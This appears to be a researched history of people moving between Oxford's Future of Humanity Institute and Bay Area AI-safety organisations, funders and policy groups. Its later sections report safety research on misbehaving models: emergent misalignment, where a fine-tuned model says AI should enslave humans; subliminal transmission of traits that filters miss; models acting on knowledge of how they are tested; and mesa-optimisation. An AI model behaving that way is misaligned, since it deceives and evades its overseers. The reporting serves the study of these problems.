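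Muehlhauser already knew people with ties to Oxford. In January 2011 he interviewed Beckstead, then a graduate student, about morality and global catastrophic risks for his series *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*. Both men later worked on the same subject at Open Philanthropy, which neither joined until at least three years after the interview. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had also become acquainted, in the 1990s, before they had an institutional link.

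In 2014 and 2015 very few people had worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, and many of them were at FHI or MIRI, which explains Open Philanthropy's choice of staff. A new foundation that wanted staff who knew the field had to recruit from these institutes or train its own. FHI's short contracts probably made its people easier to recruit. Open Philanthropy's adviser Carl Shulman already knew both institutes.

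By hiring and consulting these people, Open Philanthropy brought together people who knew FHI's researchers and people who knew MIRI's, and they could discuss both groups informally. At different times, Beckstead, Dewey and Shulman could all have told the foundation whom to ask in Oxford about a given problem, so its knowledge of FHI did not depend on Beckstead alone. Responsibility for the grants was more concentrated, with Open Philanthropy naming Beckstead as the investigator in both 2017 and 2018.

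MIRI's record is some evidence that having a former colleague inside the foundation was not enough to secure generous funding. Muehlhauser had run MIRI, a closer tie than Beckstead's fellowship at FHI, yet MIRI's first grant was small and came with unusually frank criticism. Even its later grant of $3.75 million was much less than FHI's £13.4 million. But this compares only two institutes, and Open Philanthropy did not name the investigator for MIRI's larger grant, so Muehlhauser may have had nothing to do with it.

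### Seats on the boards of Oxford charities

Beckstead kept a formal role in Oxford after he moved to California. He was a trustee of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that legally housed CEA and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and he sat on the board of its American counterpart. According to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, he stepped down from both on 23 August 2023. He had served for about eleven years, so he was on a board throughout his time at Open Philanthropy.

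After moving from Oxford to the Bay Area, he was therefore affiliated with both. Being a trustee may have done more to keep him in touch with Oxford than his memories of FHI did, since trustees have to attend meetings, read accounts and help choose senior staff.

Beckstead's seat on the board of Effective Ventures also created a more serious potential conflict of interest than his old fellowship did. By 2017 he had no continuing obligation to FHI, but a trustee has a legal duty to act in the charity's interest. Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead had led the creation of the effective altruism grant programme, funded organisations inside Effective Ventures. Whether he took part in decisions about those grants is unconfirmed.

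Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy also held such a seat, as a trustee of Effective Ventures UK from 2019 until after the crisis of late 2022. When she left, her colleague Eli Rose was due to move from the American board to the UK one to help fill the vacancies.

A commenter on *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* pointed out that every member of the American board was a current or former employee of Open Philanthropy, called this a "conflict of interest nightmare" and wanted a board that better represented the wider movement. The members at the time were Beckstead, Rose, Nicole Ross and Zachary Robinson, who later became CEA's chief executive.

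A large donor with a seat on a charity's board learns more about the charity than it would from annual reports, and can notice trouble earlier. But if the donor's staff fill the whole board, nobody on it is independent enough to tell the donor that it is wrong.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now generally discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of organisations that the foundation funds or might fund, and suggests that they attend as observers or offer detailed feedback instead. The public summary of the 2025 rules had no section on board service. Under the current policy, someone in Beckstead's position would find it harder to work at the San Francisco foundation while serving as a trustee of an Oxford charity.

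### The FTX Future Fund

In November 2021 Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to become chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. There he ran the Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects. *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* in The Block reports that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year.

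Even the lower figure was more than five times the maximum value of FHI's 2018 awards. For a few months, people in Oxford and Berkeley who worked on AI risk had a second very large funder, which in principle made them less dependent on Open Philanthropy. But Beckstead, who headed the new fund, had spent the previous seven years at Open Philanthropy in San Francisco, so applicants who had failed to convince him there might not have had much more success with the new fund.

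FTX collapsed in November 2022. The whole Future Fund team resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November, Reynolds (2022) reported the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. The team wrote that it could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded them. It expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

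The collapse of the cryptocurrency company FTX also led to the end of Beckstead's last documented post at an Oxford charity, nine years after he had left FHI. From November 2022 he took no part in Effective Ventures board business connected with FTX. This excluded him from so much of the boards' work that he and the other trustees agreed he should leave.

It is hard to assign him to a circle for his year at the fund, because FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas and the location of the Future Fund's main office is unconfirmed. He had changed employers, but he may not have left the Bay Area.

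### From grants to legislation

After the Future Fund, Beckstead moved from grantmaking to public policy. His *About Me* page lists, without dates, work as a consultant on AI safety and governance and as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. By February 2025 he had started the Secure AI Project, which proposes and lobbies for laws to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. He describes himself on his page as its founder, while a 2026 press release from Tom Steyer's campaign, *Secure AI Project endorses Tom Steyer for governor*, calls him co-founder and chief executive.

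The Secure AI Project's first major success was a California law, SB 53. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by promoting it and working on it with the legislator who introduces it. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the Secure AI Project as one of SB 53's three sponsors, with the youth-led group Encode AI and Economic Security California Action. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 was an attempt at a narrower version that he might sign.

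SB 53 relies mostly on openness. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

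Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists these concessions to opponents, who included the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. Anthropic supported the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported.

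In 2026 the Secure AI Project took similar proposals to other states. In Utah it backed H.B. 286, which would require the largest AI companies to publish and follow plans covering severe risks and harm to children. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the bill would not set rigid technical rules or create a new regulator. The group also lobbied for related bills in Nebraska and Tennessee.

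This drew opponents' attention to Beckstead's career, though they had little interest in Oxford. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) noted that both he and the Secure AI Project's policy director had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats. It also reported that the Secure AI Project and Encode AI had spent a combined total of nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska by mid-March. A spokesman replied that the group supports legislators of both parties and that much of the interest comes from the officials themselves. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, so any funding from Coefficient Giving is unconfirmed.

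The group's next success was in Illinois, which adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, as arguing that AI companies currently "grade their own homework". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, SB 315, while Chamber of Progress objected that companies would have to open sensitive systems to untested auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), leading AI companies must now submit to annual outside audits of whether they are keeping their own safety commitments.

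## From the Future of Humanity Institute to AI companies, 2015–2021

When Beckstead left Oxford in 2014, someone who wanted to work on AI safety at a company had almost nowhere to apply. OpenAI did not exist yet, and DeepMind's technical safety team was still very small two years later. By 2021, several people who had been affiliated with FHI had worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. FHI's share of the credit for their later work depends on what each of them did at FHI and for how long, and popular accounts are imprecise about both.

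### Why so many people left

More funding let FHI hire more people, who could then leave for AI companies. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave FHI researchers $1.8 million in its first round of AI safety grants. The European Research Council added €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty, and Open Philanthropy later gave much larger grants.

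According to Sandberg, FHI used short contracts so that it could take chances on people. He says it is practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so FHI let a contract expire if someone had not worked out well. He thinks the short contracts also put off careerists, who would have wanted more security.

The contract terms allow a rough estimate of turnover. If contracts last two and a half years on average and FHI extends 30% of them, an institute with 40 staff loses about 11 people a year (40 ÷ 2.5 × 0.7). With two-year contracts it loses 14, and with three-year contracts 9. FHI had 40 staff only briefly, and the 30% is Sandberg's guess, so the estimate could easily be off by several people a year. Even so, FHI could have supplied researchers to other employers every year without anyone resigning.

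According to Sandberg, FHI would take up a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, and leave it to others once it had become respectable. This was sensible for a small institute, but it meant that a researcher who wanted to keep working on a topic might have to leave FHI.

Pay probably mattered too. Ough describes a Yale law graduate who came to FHI as an unpaid intern and then took an administrative job that paid almost nothing because of the university's salary rules. People with doctorates in machine learning gave up even more pay by staying, since companies were competing to hire them.

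### A programme designed for people who would leave

In 2018 FHI began to train people as well as hire them. Sandberg recalls that job applicants were often too attached to a narrow topic and not interested enough in connecting it to other people's research. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, paid early-career researchers for two years and let them decide how to spend most of their time. It accepted nine of about 150 applicants in its first round and ten of about 250 in its second.

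Scholars could join supervised six-week projects, and in their second year they chose a larger project lasting three to six months. Each scholar met an adviser every fortnight. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, the institute was happy for scholars to make long visits elsewhere or to leave early for another opportunity. It hoped many would later work in or near its fields, and counted grantmaking and community-building as good outcomes alongside research.

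Some scholars visited the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, though FHI gave no dates or hosts. A 2019 paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization", is firmer evidence of a link. Its authors included Chris van Merwijk, one of the first scholars, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. The paper argues that a trained AI system may pursue a goal of its own that just happened to match the intended one during training. For example, if the exit of every practice maze is green, a system may learn to look for green things instead of exits.

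In 2018, FHI also began paying for some Oxford students' doctorates, in subjects from law to zoology. These students took part in FHI's research and could later get jobs there, though the scholarships were not jobs.

The loosest connection was the Future of Humanity Institute's six-week *Summer Research Fellowship*. It took 27 people from about 300 applicants in 2020, when FHI had around 40 staff. One summer could therefore put FHI on more people's CVs than the scholars programme did in its first two rounds. Counts of former FHI staff can also mistakenly include interns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI in 2023, was an FHI intern when he worked with the economist Philip Trammell on how economic growth affects existential risk. Calling him a former FHI researcher would be accurate but would suggest a much longer stay.

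Much of the money for this training came from San Francisco. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £1,298,023 to hire more scholars. Beckstead was not the named investigator this time. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, a committee reviewed the proposal and combined its members' judgements to set the amount. Later that year the university froze FHI's hiring, so FHI could not take on new scholars.

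### Where the first scholars went

Ten research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) finished together, almost certainly in autumn 2020. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of the eight who agreed to have them published, and none of the eight was going to an AI company.

Five stayed in Oxford. Van Merwijk joined FHI's AI safety team, Cassidy Nelson continued as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team, and Max Daniel became project manager of the scholars programme. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer of a doctoral place at Oxford, partly funded by DeepMind, and an affiliate title at FHI. Carina Prunkl moved to the university's new Institute for Ethics in AI.

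Of the other three, Ashwin Acharya went to a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University in Washington, Xavier Tierney began a master's degree at the London School of Economics, and Ozzie Gooen had a grant of $200,000 to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Gooen may have been the only one bound for the Bay Area, but his location that autumn is unconfirmed.

This cohort gives little support to the idea that FHI's main training programme supplied staff to Silicon Valley. Because the cohort is complete, it is better evidence than a selection of people who became well known. But these are first jobs, and some of the eight may have joined companies later. The two who kept their plans private may also have been joining companies. Where the later scholars went is unconfirmed.

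### Jan Leike

Jan Leike is probably the best-known former FHI researcher at an AI company. After completing a doctorate in machine learning at the Australian National University, he was a postdoctoral researcher at FHI for about six months, probably in 2016, and then joined DeepMind in London.

Leike gave his reasons for leaving FHI for DeepMind in Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. His doctorate had been mainly theoretical, and he chose FHI because he wanted to do more theory. He then came to think that experiments were more valuable, because few people had tried them and progress seemed easier, and that DeepMind was a better place to do them. He left long before a normal FHI contract would have run out.

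He stayed in touch with Oxford and kept the title of research associate. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him discussing AI safety in an FHI meeting room in January 2018. In 2020 and 2021 he wrote with Prunkl and others in Oxford about a new requirement that machine learning researchers discuss the wider effects of their work.

Leike entered the Bay Area circle only in 2021, when he joined OpenAI, where he became head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2023 he began co-leading a project to work out within four years how to align systems far more capable than humans. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. He doesn't count as a mover between the two circles, because he spent about four years in London in between.

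### Who invented learning from human feedback

In his book, Ough writes that Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI". In his magazine article about the institute, he makes this claim only about Leike. Developers of all the major language models now use the method.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, which is difficult when nobody can write down exactly what a good result is. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without defining what a backflip is. A person watched pairs of video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward predictor, learned to predict those choices and used its predictions to reward the robot. The robot learned by trial and error to earn as much of this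 reward as possible.

Leike also described how this can go wrong. If people stop giving feedback while the robot is still learning, it begins to move in ways not covered by the feedback used to train the reward predictor. The predictor still assigns rewards to these movements with no indication of uncertainty, and the robot learns strange movements that nobody wanted.

Ough's order of events is right for Leike, who had left FHI's staff before the paper appeared. But Leike did the work at DeepMind, after deciding that the theoretical work he had come to FHI to do was less useful than experiments. His time in Oxford may have helped him reach that decision, though he does not say so in the interview.

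The claim is much weaker for Christiano. He took his doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined OpenAI in 2017. According to METR's *Paul Christiano* page, he led the research for the human feedback paper there. His link with FHI was an associate title, which the EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* entry lists alongside his main job in the Bay Area. The date he received the title is unconfirmed and may have been after the paper. There is no sign that he was ever on FHI's staff, so he should not be counted among the people who left it.

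FHI deserves more credit for some related work. Also in 2017, Owain Evans of FHI and several co-authors published "Trial without Error", in which a person watches a system as it learns and blocks any disastrous action. Another program learns from these interventions and eventually takes over the blocking. Both projects clearly involve human oversight, but that doesn't show that the backflip experiment came from Oxford.

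Christiano matters more for linking the Oxford and Bay Area circles from California. He had a title at FHI while he worked at OpenAI, and he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, which funded FHI. Carl Shulman also had both an Oxford title and an advisory role at the foundation.

In 2021 Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose project for testing AI models became METR. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* page, his job was to design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security. He returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in August 2026 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

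### Brundage, Dafoe and Leung

The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, the study of how companies and states should manage AI. He published the first research agenda for the programme, which later became GovAI, in 2018. AI governance barely existed as a field, so the programme had to train people or recruit them from other disciplines.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute often wrote about the companies that would later hire people like them. In 2020, for example, Allan Dafoe, Jade Leung and four others proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to share its profits widely if they became extraordinarily large. Such a proposal needs someone inside a company to argue for it, so a job at OpenAI could look like a continuation of the same project to people doing this work.

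Miles Brundage worked on AI policy at FHI, though his post and dates there are unconfirmed. He was the lead author of a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI, which grew out of an FHI workshop held the year before. His co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Brundage moved to OpenAI, probably in 2018. Since he already had co-authors there, the report was probably a better introduction than FHI's name alone. He left the company in 2024, and his post in 2026 is unconfirmed.

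Dafoe later joined DeepMind, probably in 2021, the year GovAI left the university. Like Leike, he left the Oxford circle without entering the Bay Area one. He was already an established academic when he arrived at FHI, which gave him the chance to build a team.

Leung is the clearest example of someone who came to the subject in Oxford. She studied civil engineering in Auckland and environmental policy at Cambridge before winning a Rhodes scholarship to Oxford in 2016. Three years later she completed a doctorate on who will govern artificial intelligence. She also co-founded GovAI and was its first head of research and partnerships.

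She then became governance lead at OpenAI, although the date of that move is unconfirmed. In October 2023 she returned to Britain to join the government body now called the AI Security Institute, where she was chief technology officer. She became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025, had given up both jobs by September 2026, and is now the institute's vice chair. When she entered government, she had worked in both circles but no longer held a post in either.

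### How much of the outflow reached the Bay Area

Leike, Brundage, Dafoe, Leung and the eight scholars all held posts at FHI, and their next steps are at least roughly known. Of these twelve people, five stayed in Oxford, three went to London (Leike, Dafoe and Tierney), two went to the Bay Area (Brundage and Leung) and one went to Washington. Gooen's destination is uncertain. None of the twelve went straight into a permanent government job, though Sandberg mentions that several junior researchers spent time on loan to government departments.

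Even two out of twelve may be misleading, since the four who were not scholars are in the sample because they became prominent. A better denominator would be everyone who left. If FHI averaged only 20 staff from 2015 to 2021, Sandberg's contract figures imply about 40 departures in those seven years. The only people known to have moved directly to the Bay Area in or around that period are Brundage, Leung and Daniel Dewey, the last of whom joined Open Philanthropy. Others surely made the same move unnoticed, since a junior researcher's change of job leaves little public trace. But dozens would have had to do so for the Bay Area to be the usual destination.

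DeepMind, in London, was close to Oxford, employed leading machine learning researchers, and already had ties to FHI. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at an FHI conference in 2011, and in 2016 FHI's Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau wrote a paper on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption.

FHI also had a link to Washington through Jason Matheny, whom Sandberg calls an FHI alumnus. Matheny started forecasting tournaments for the American government and later founded the Georgetown centre that hired Acharya. An FHI researcher could therefore move into American policy work without knowing anybody in California.

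### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and 80,000 Hours

Two nonprofits also connected Oxford with the Bay Area in these years, by quite different means.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university groups that study existential risk. It can hire a contractor or buy equipment for them faster than a university can. BERI supported FHI, but the amounts, dates and number of people involved are unconfirmed.

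This kind of help was valuable to FHI. Early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit was offered a donation to expand a Covid forecasting project, partly by hiring outside software engineers. According to Ough, accepting the money through the university proved too difficult, and the expansion never happened. An outside employer such as BERI could in principle avoid that problem. It would also complicate any count of careers by employer, since an assistant on BERI's payroll might work with FHI every day but be counted under Berkeley.

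80,000 Hours, the careers charity that began in Oxford, moved its whole team to the Bay Area, probably in 2017, and back to Britain, probably in 2019, though both dates are unconfirmed. A team that moves together brings many contacts at once, but its members mostly know the same people. The charity settled in London when it returned, so the move back helped Oxford less than the earlier move had helped the Bay Area.

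The advice 80,000 Hours published may have mattered more than where it was based. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Leike told listeners to study computer science and mathematics, publish a paper, take a doctorate in machine learning and meet researchers at the big conferences. He said that DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with that background, and 80,000 Hours put links to jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI on the same page. People could follow this advice without any involvement with FHI, so a charity founded in Oxford was helping companies to recruit without relying on Oxford's institutes.

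### Training people or hosting them

FHI may have found promising people early and given them skills that companies later wanted, or it may have briefly employed people who would have reached the same companies anyway. The second explanation fits Leike better. He was already a trained machine learning researcher, and six months was little time to retrain him. He also had another way into DeepMind, because his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had supervised Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

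Leung fits the first view. Her earlier degrees did not suggest a career in AI, and she helped build the Oxford programme that made her an obvious candidate for a governance job. The university deserves some credit, since she wrote her doctorate in its politics department, but few places in 2017 would have let a student help found a research group on AI governance. Brundage falls between the two views. He already knew the field when he arrived, but FHI gave him the workshop and the time to lead a large report, which was a kind of training.

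FHI probably made more difference in governance than in technical research. A talented programmer could learn machine learning at dozens of universities, and companies knew how to test for that skill. Governance had no standard degree and hardly any other groups to join. If FHI had never existed, OpenAI would still have found machine learning researchers, but its early governance staff might have been different people.

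The scholars programme offers the best chance of testing this. A fairer test than counting successful alumni would compare the scholars with applicants who reached the final interviews and just missed a place. A count alone would exaggerate FHI's effect, because an institute that picks nine people out of 150 will pick some who would have done well anyway. If similar numbers of both groups were working on AI safety five years later, the two years in Oxford made little difference to whether people stayed in the field. The names of unsuccessful applicants are private, so only someone with access to FHI's old files could make the comparison.

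## Owain Evans: from Oxford to a research group in Berkeley, 2015–2026

Owain Evans wrote with both Leike and Brundage while he was at FHI, but he left Oxford far more gradually than either did. He joined the institute in 2015, took a second job in San Francisco in 2019, and still gave Oxford as his affiliation in September 2023. He now runs Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies deception and other unwanted behaviour in language models, the systems behind chatbots.

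### Dating the move

Evans studied philosophy and mathematics at Columbia University and finished a doctorate in philosophy at MIT in 2015. One of his two doctoral supervisors worked on machine learning. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a postdoctoral researcher at FHI from 2015 to 2017 and a research scientist there from 2017. He was therefore among the minority who stayed beyond a first contract.

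In 2019 he became a visiting scholar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. That year he also became a research scientist at Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that later created the AI research assistant Elicit. His CV, whose newest papers date from 2020, lists his jobs at Ought and FHI as current, so he held jobs in the Bay Area and Oxford at the same time. How he divided his time between them is unconfirmed.

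It is harder to say when the Oxford post ended. Evans gave a seminar in Toronto on 15 February 2023 (University of Toronto, *SRI Seminar Series*, 2023), and his hosts introduced him as a research associate of FHI. FHI gave that title to outsiders such as Hanson, so Evans may already have left his salaried job, or his hosts may have used the term loosely. His September 2023 paper lists an Oxford affiliation, but academics often keep an old affiliation on a paper they began before leaving.

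On an archived copy of his homepage, Evans describes his time at Oxford as over and calls himself research lead of a "new AI Safety group in Berkeley". The heading above his recent papers is dated July 2023, but the page includes a paper from July 2024 and an interview from that August, so the year in the heading is probably a typo for 2024. Some profiles list him as living in Berkeley from 2022. He had certainly left Oxford by August 2024 and had probably been working mainly in Berkeley for at least a year by then.

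The university's freeze on hiring at FHI, which began in 2020, is a more plausible cause of Evans's move than FHI's closure on 16 April 2024, the date Ough records. The closure came too late to explain the move, because a funder was already paying for Evans's own research project a year earlier. During the freeze, someone who wanted to build a team could do so in Berkeley but not at FHI. Whether Evans moved for this reason is unconfirmed.

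### Learning what people want

At FHI, Evans first studied how a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Suppose someone sets out for lunch at a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. A program that assumes people always choose what they want will conclude that this person prefers doughnuts.

In 2016 Evans published a way round this with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. Their program allows for false beliefs and weak self-control. It compares many combinations of wants and weaknesses to find the one that best explains everything the person did. If our diner takes a longer route the next day to avoid the doughnut shop, the doughnut was probably a lapse.

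The approach depends on a good list of the ways people go wrong. In 2017, Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, wrote an essay about what happens when the list is bad. The program may then mistake a habit or a misunderstanding for something the person really wants.

Evans had collaborators in the Bay Area well before he had a job there, although Stanford is not part of the Bay Area circle. He and Stuhlmüller shared a grant of $227,000 from the Future of Life Institute for 2015 to 2018 and another of $225,000 for the three years after that. When Evans took a job in 2019 at Ought, which Stuhlmüller founded, the two had been writing papers together for about four years, so he needed no introduction from FHI.

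The second grant funded research on "factored cognition", also a main interest of Ought's. The idea is to split a hard problem into small pieces and give each piece to someone who sees little of the rest. If that works, people might be able to supervise an AI on problems too difficult for any one of them to check. Evans and his colleagues tried it with human volunteers, who solved mathematics problems in relays and judged arguments one step at a time.

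### The survey of AI experts

The press took more notice of a survey Evans carried out with Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang. Grace listed two affiliations on the paper, FHI in Oxford and her Berkeley project AI Impacts.

FHI had polled experts before. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups a short questionnaire about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used a more demanding standard, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

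In May and June 2016, Evans and his colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. The median respondent put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

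Some respondents got a slightly different question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. For them the 50% point was 122 years away. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two answers ought to have been close. The wording also affected forecasts in another way, as answers differed depending on whether respondents gave the year for a set probability or the probability by a set year. The survey is good evidence that many researchers took very capable AI seriously in 2016, but much weaker evidence about when it would arrive.

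### TruthfulQA

By 2021 Evans had turned to language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions from a model, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

Larger models did worse, which was surprising at the time because they were better at most things. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people write down many misconceptions, so a model that gets better at prediction can also get better at reproducing them.

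Stephanie Lin was one of Evans's mentees, and her co-author Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI, whose model did badly on their test. The test was devised partly at FHI, so the collaboration was a practical link between Oxford and an AI company.

### What language models learn by accident

The best-known result from the period of the move is a simple failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning that they trained it a little further, on sentences about celebrities they had invented. One sentence stated that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne. When the question followed the order of the training sentence, as in "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time, but it scored only 0.1% when given the name and asked for the description.

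They tried different models, paraphrases and a much larger set of facts, but none of these helped. The problem lay in what the model had learned from training, because it could easily make the same inference when the sentence was included in the question.

They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid discussing private people. Meta's Llama models, tested without any such training, had a similar gap. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) at least partly overcame the problem by training models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which gave far better results on reversed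 questions.

This matters for safety because a model might read during training about how its developers test it, then later act on that knowledge without anyone mentioning the test. Evans and his collaborators wanted to know how much models can work out this way. In the reversal curse, they work out less than one would expect. In 2025 the group published two cases where models learned much more than anyone had meant to teach them.

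The first was emergent misalignment. Jan Betley, Evans and six others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that writes insecure code without warning the user.

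*Nature* published a version of this work in January 2026. By then the team had found the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

The second result, subliminal learning, came out in July 2025. The team made one model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning, though none of the lists mentioned owls. The effect disappears when the two models are built from different base models. But companies often train one model on another's output, and a filter for harmful text would not flag a list of numbers.

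### What he took with him

Evans brought his interest in truthfulness from Oxford. His group shares its name with "Truthful AI", a 2021 paper on how to build and govern AI that does not lie, which he wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI and six others. That October, they took readers' questions for two days in *AMA on Truthful AI* (2021). In 2023 Evans helped design a lie detector for language models that asks a model a fixed series of questions unrelated to the suspected lie.

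Nearly all of Evans's work in Berkeley is about what models have learned and how training changes them. This was a new subject for him, and he did not continue his research on human preferences there. The two lines of research are perhaps similar, since in 2016 he was using people's behaviour to infer what they wanted, and in 2025 he was using a model's answers to infer what it had learned.

TruthfulQA appeared two years before Evans had a group in Berkeley, so Berkeley does not explain his change of subject. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, anyone interested in AI safety had a new kind of system to study, wherever they lived.

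His co-authors changed much more than his interests did. I left out of the count three works with very long author lists.

Evans names 42 co-authors on the remaining papers from 2015 to 2022 and 47 on those from 2023 to 2025. Only Hilton and Yarin Gal are on both lists. Hilton helped with subliminal learning, and Gal, an Oxford machine learning researcher, worked on the lie detector with Jan Brauner, formerly of FHI. None of the earlier Oxford co-authors appears after 2023.

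Measured by co-authorship, only one of Evans's Oxford links outlasted the start of his move, and it ended soon after. But this measure misses some contacts, because several people Evans knew from Oxford, including Leike, had also gone to the Bay Area, where he could see them without writing another paper with them. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of "Truthful AI", went to Open Philanthropy and then to Redwood Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. William Saunders, whom Evans mentored in 2017, has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

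### Who paid for the group

The first funding came in April 2023. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* describes three grants, totalling $408,971, for research led by Evans on "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's page put the total at $443,716. The grants covered salaries, office space and computing, and went to three nonprofits, including the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had also supported FHI.

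In 2023 Open Philanthropy also recommended a larger grant for a new research group under Evans that would test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Open Philanthropy first listed the grant on its site as $838,620, then raised the figure to $1,171,120 in a February 2025 update. Most lists of grants repeat the second figure, but Good Ventures lists $1,652,076 after a further update in July 2025. Open Philanthropy probably added money as the group grew, though it gives no reason for the changes.

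After Evans left an Oxford institute, his new group's money came through Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity with Oxford roots. The charity was the formal recipient, and was the American counterpart of the one that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Established charities often receive money and handle payroll for new research groups until the groups can do so themselves. Beckstead was still on the charity's board when it received its share of the April award, but it is unconfirmed whether he had anything to do with the award.

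### From mentoring to a standing route

Evans has taken on junior researchers since his second year at FHI. He lists 39 of them on his homepage. Twelve date from 2016 to 2018, none from 2019 or 2020, and 27 from 2021 onwards.

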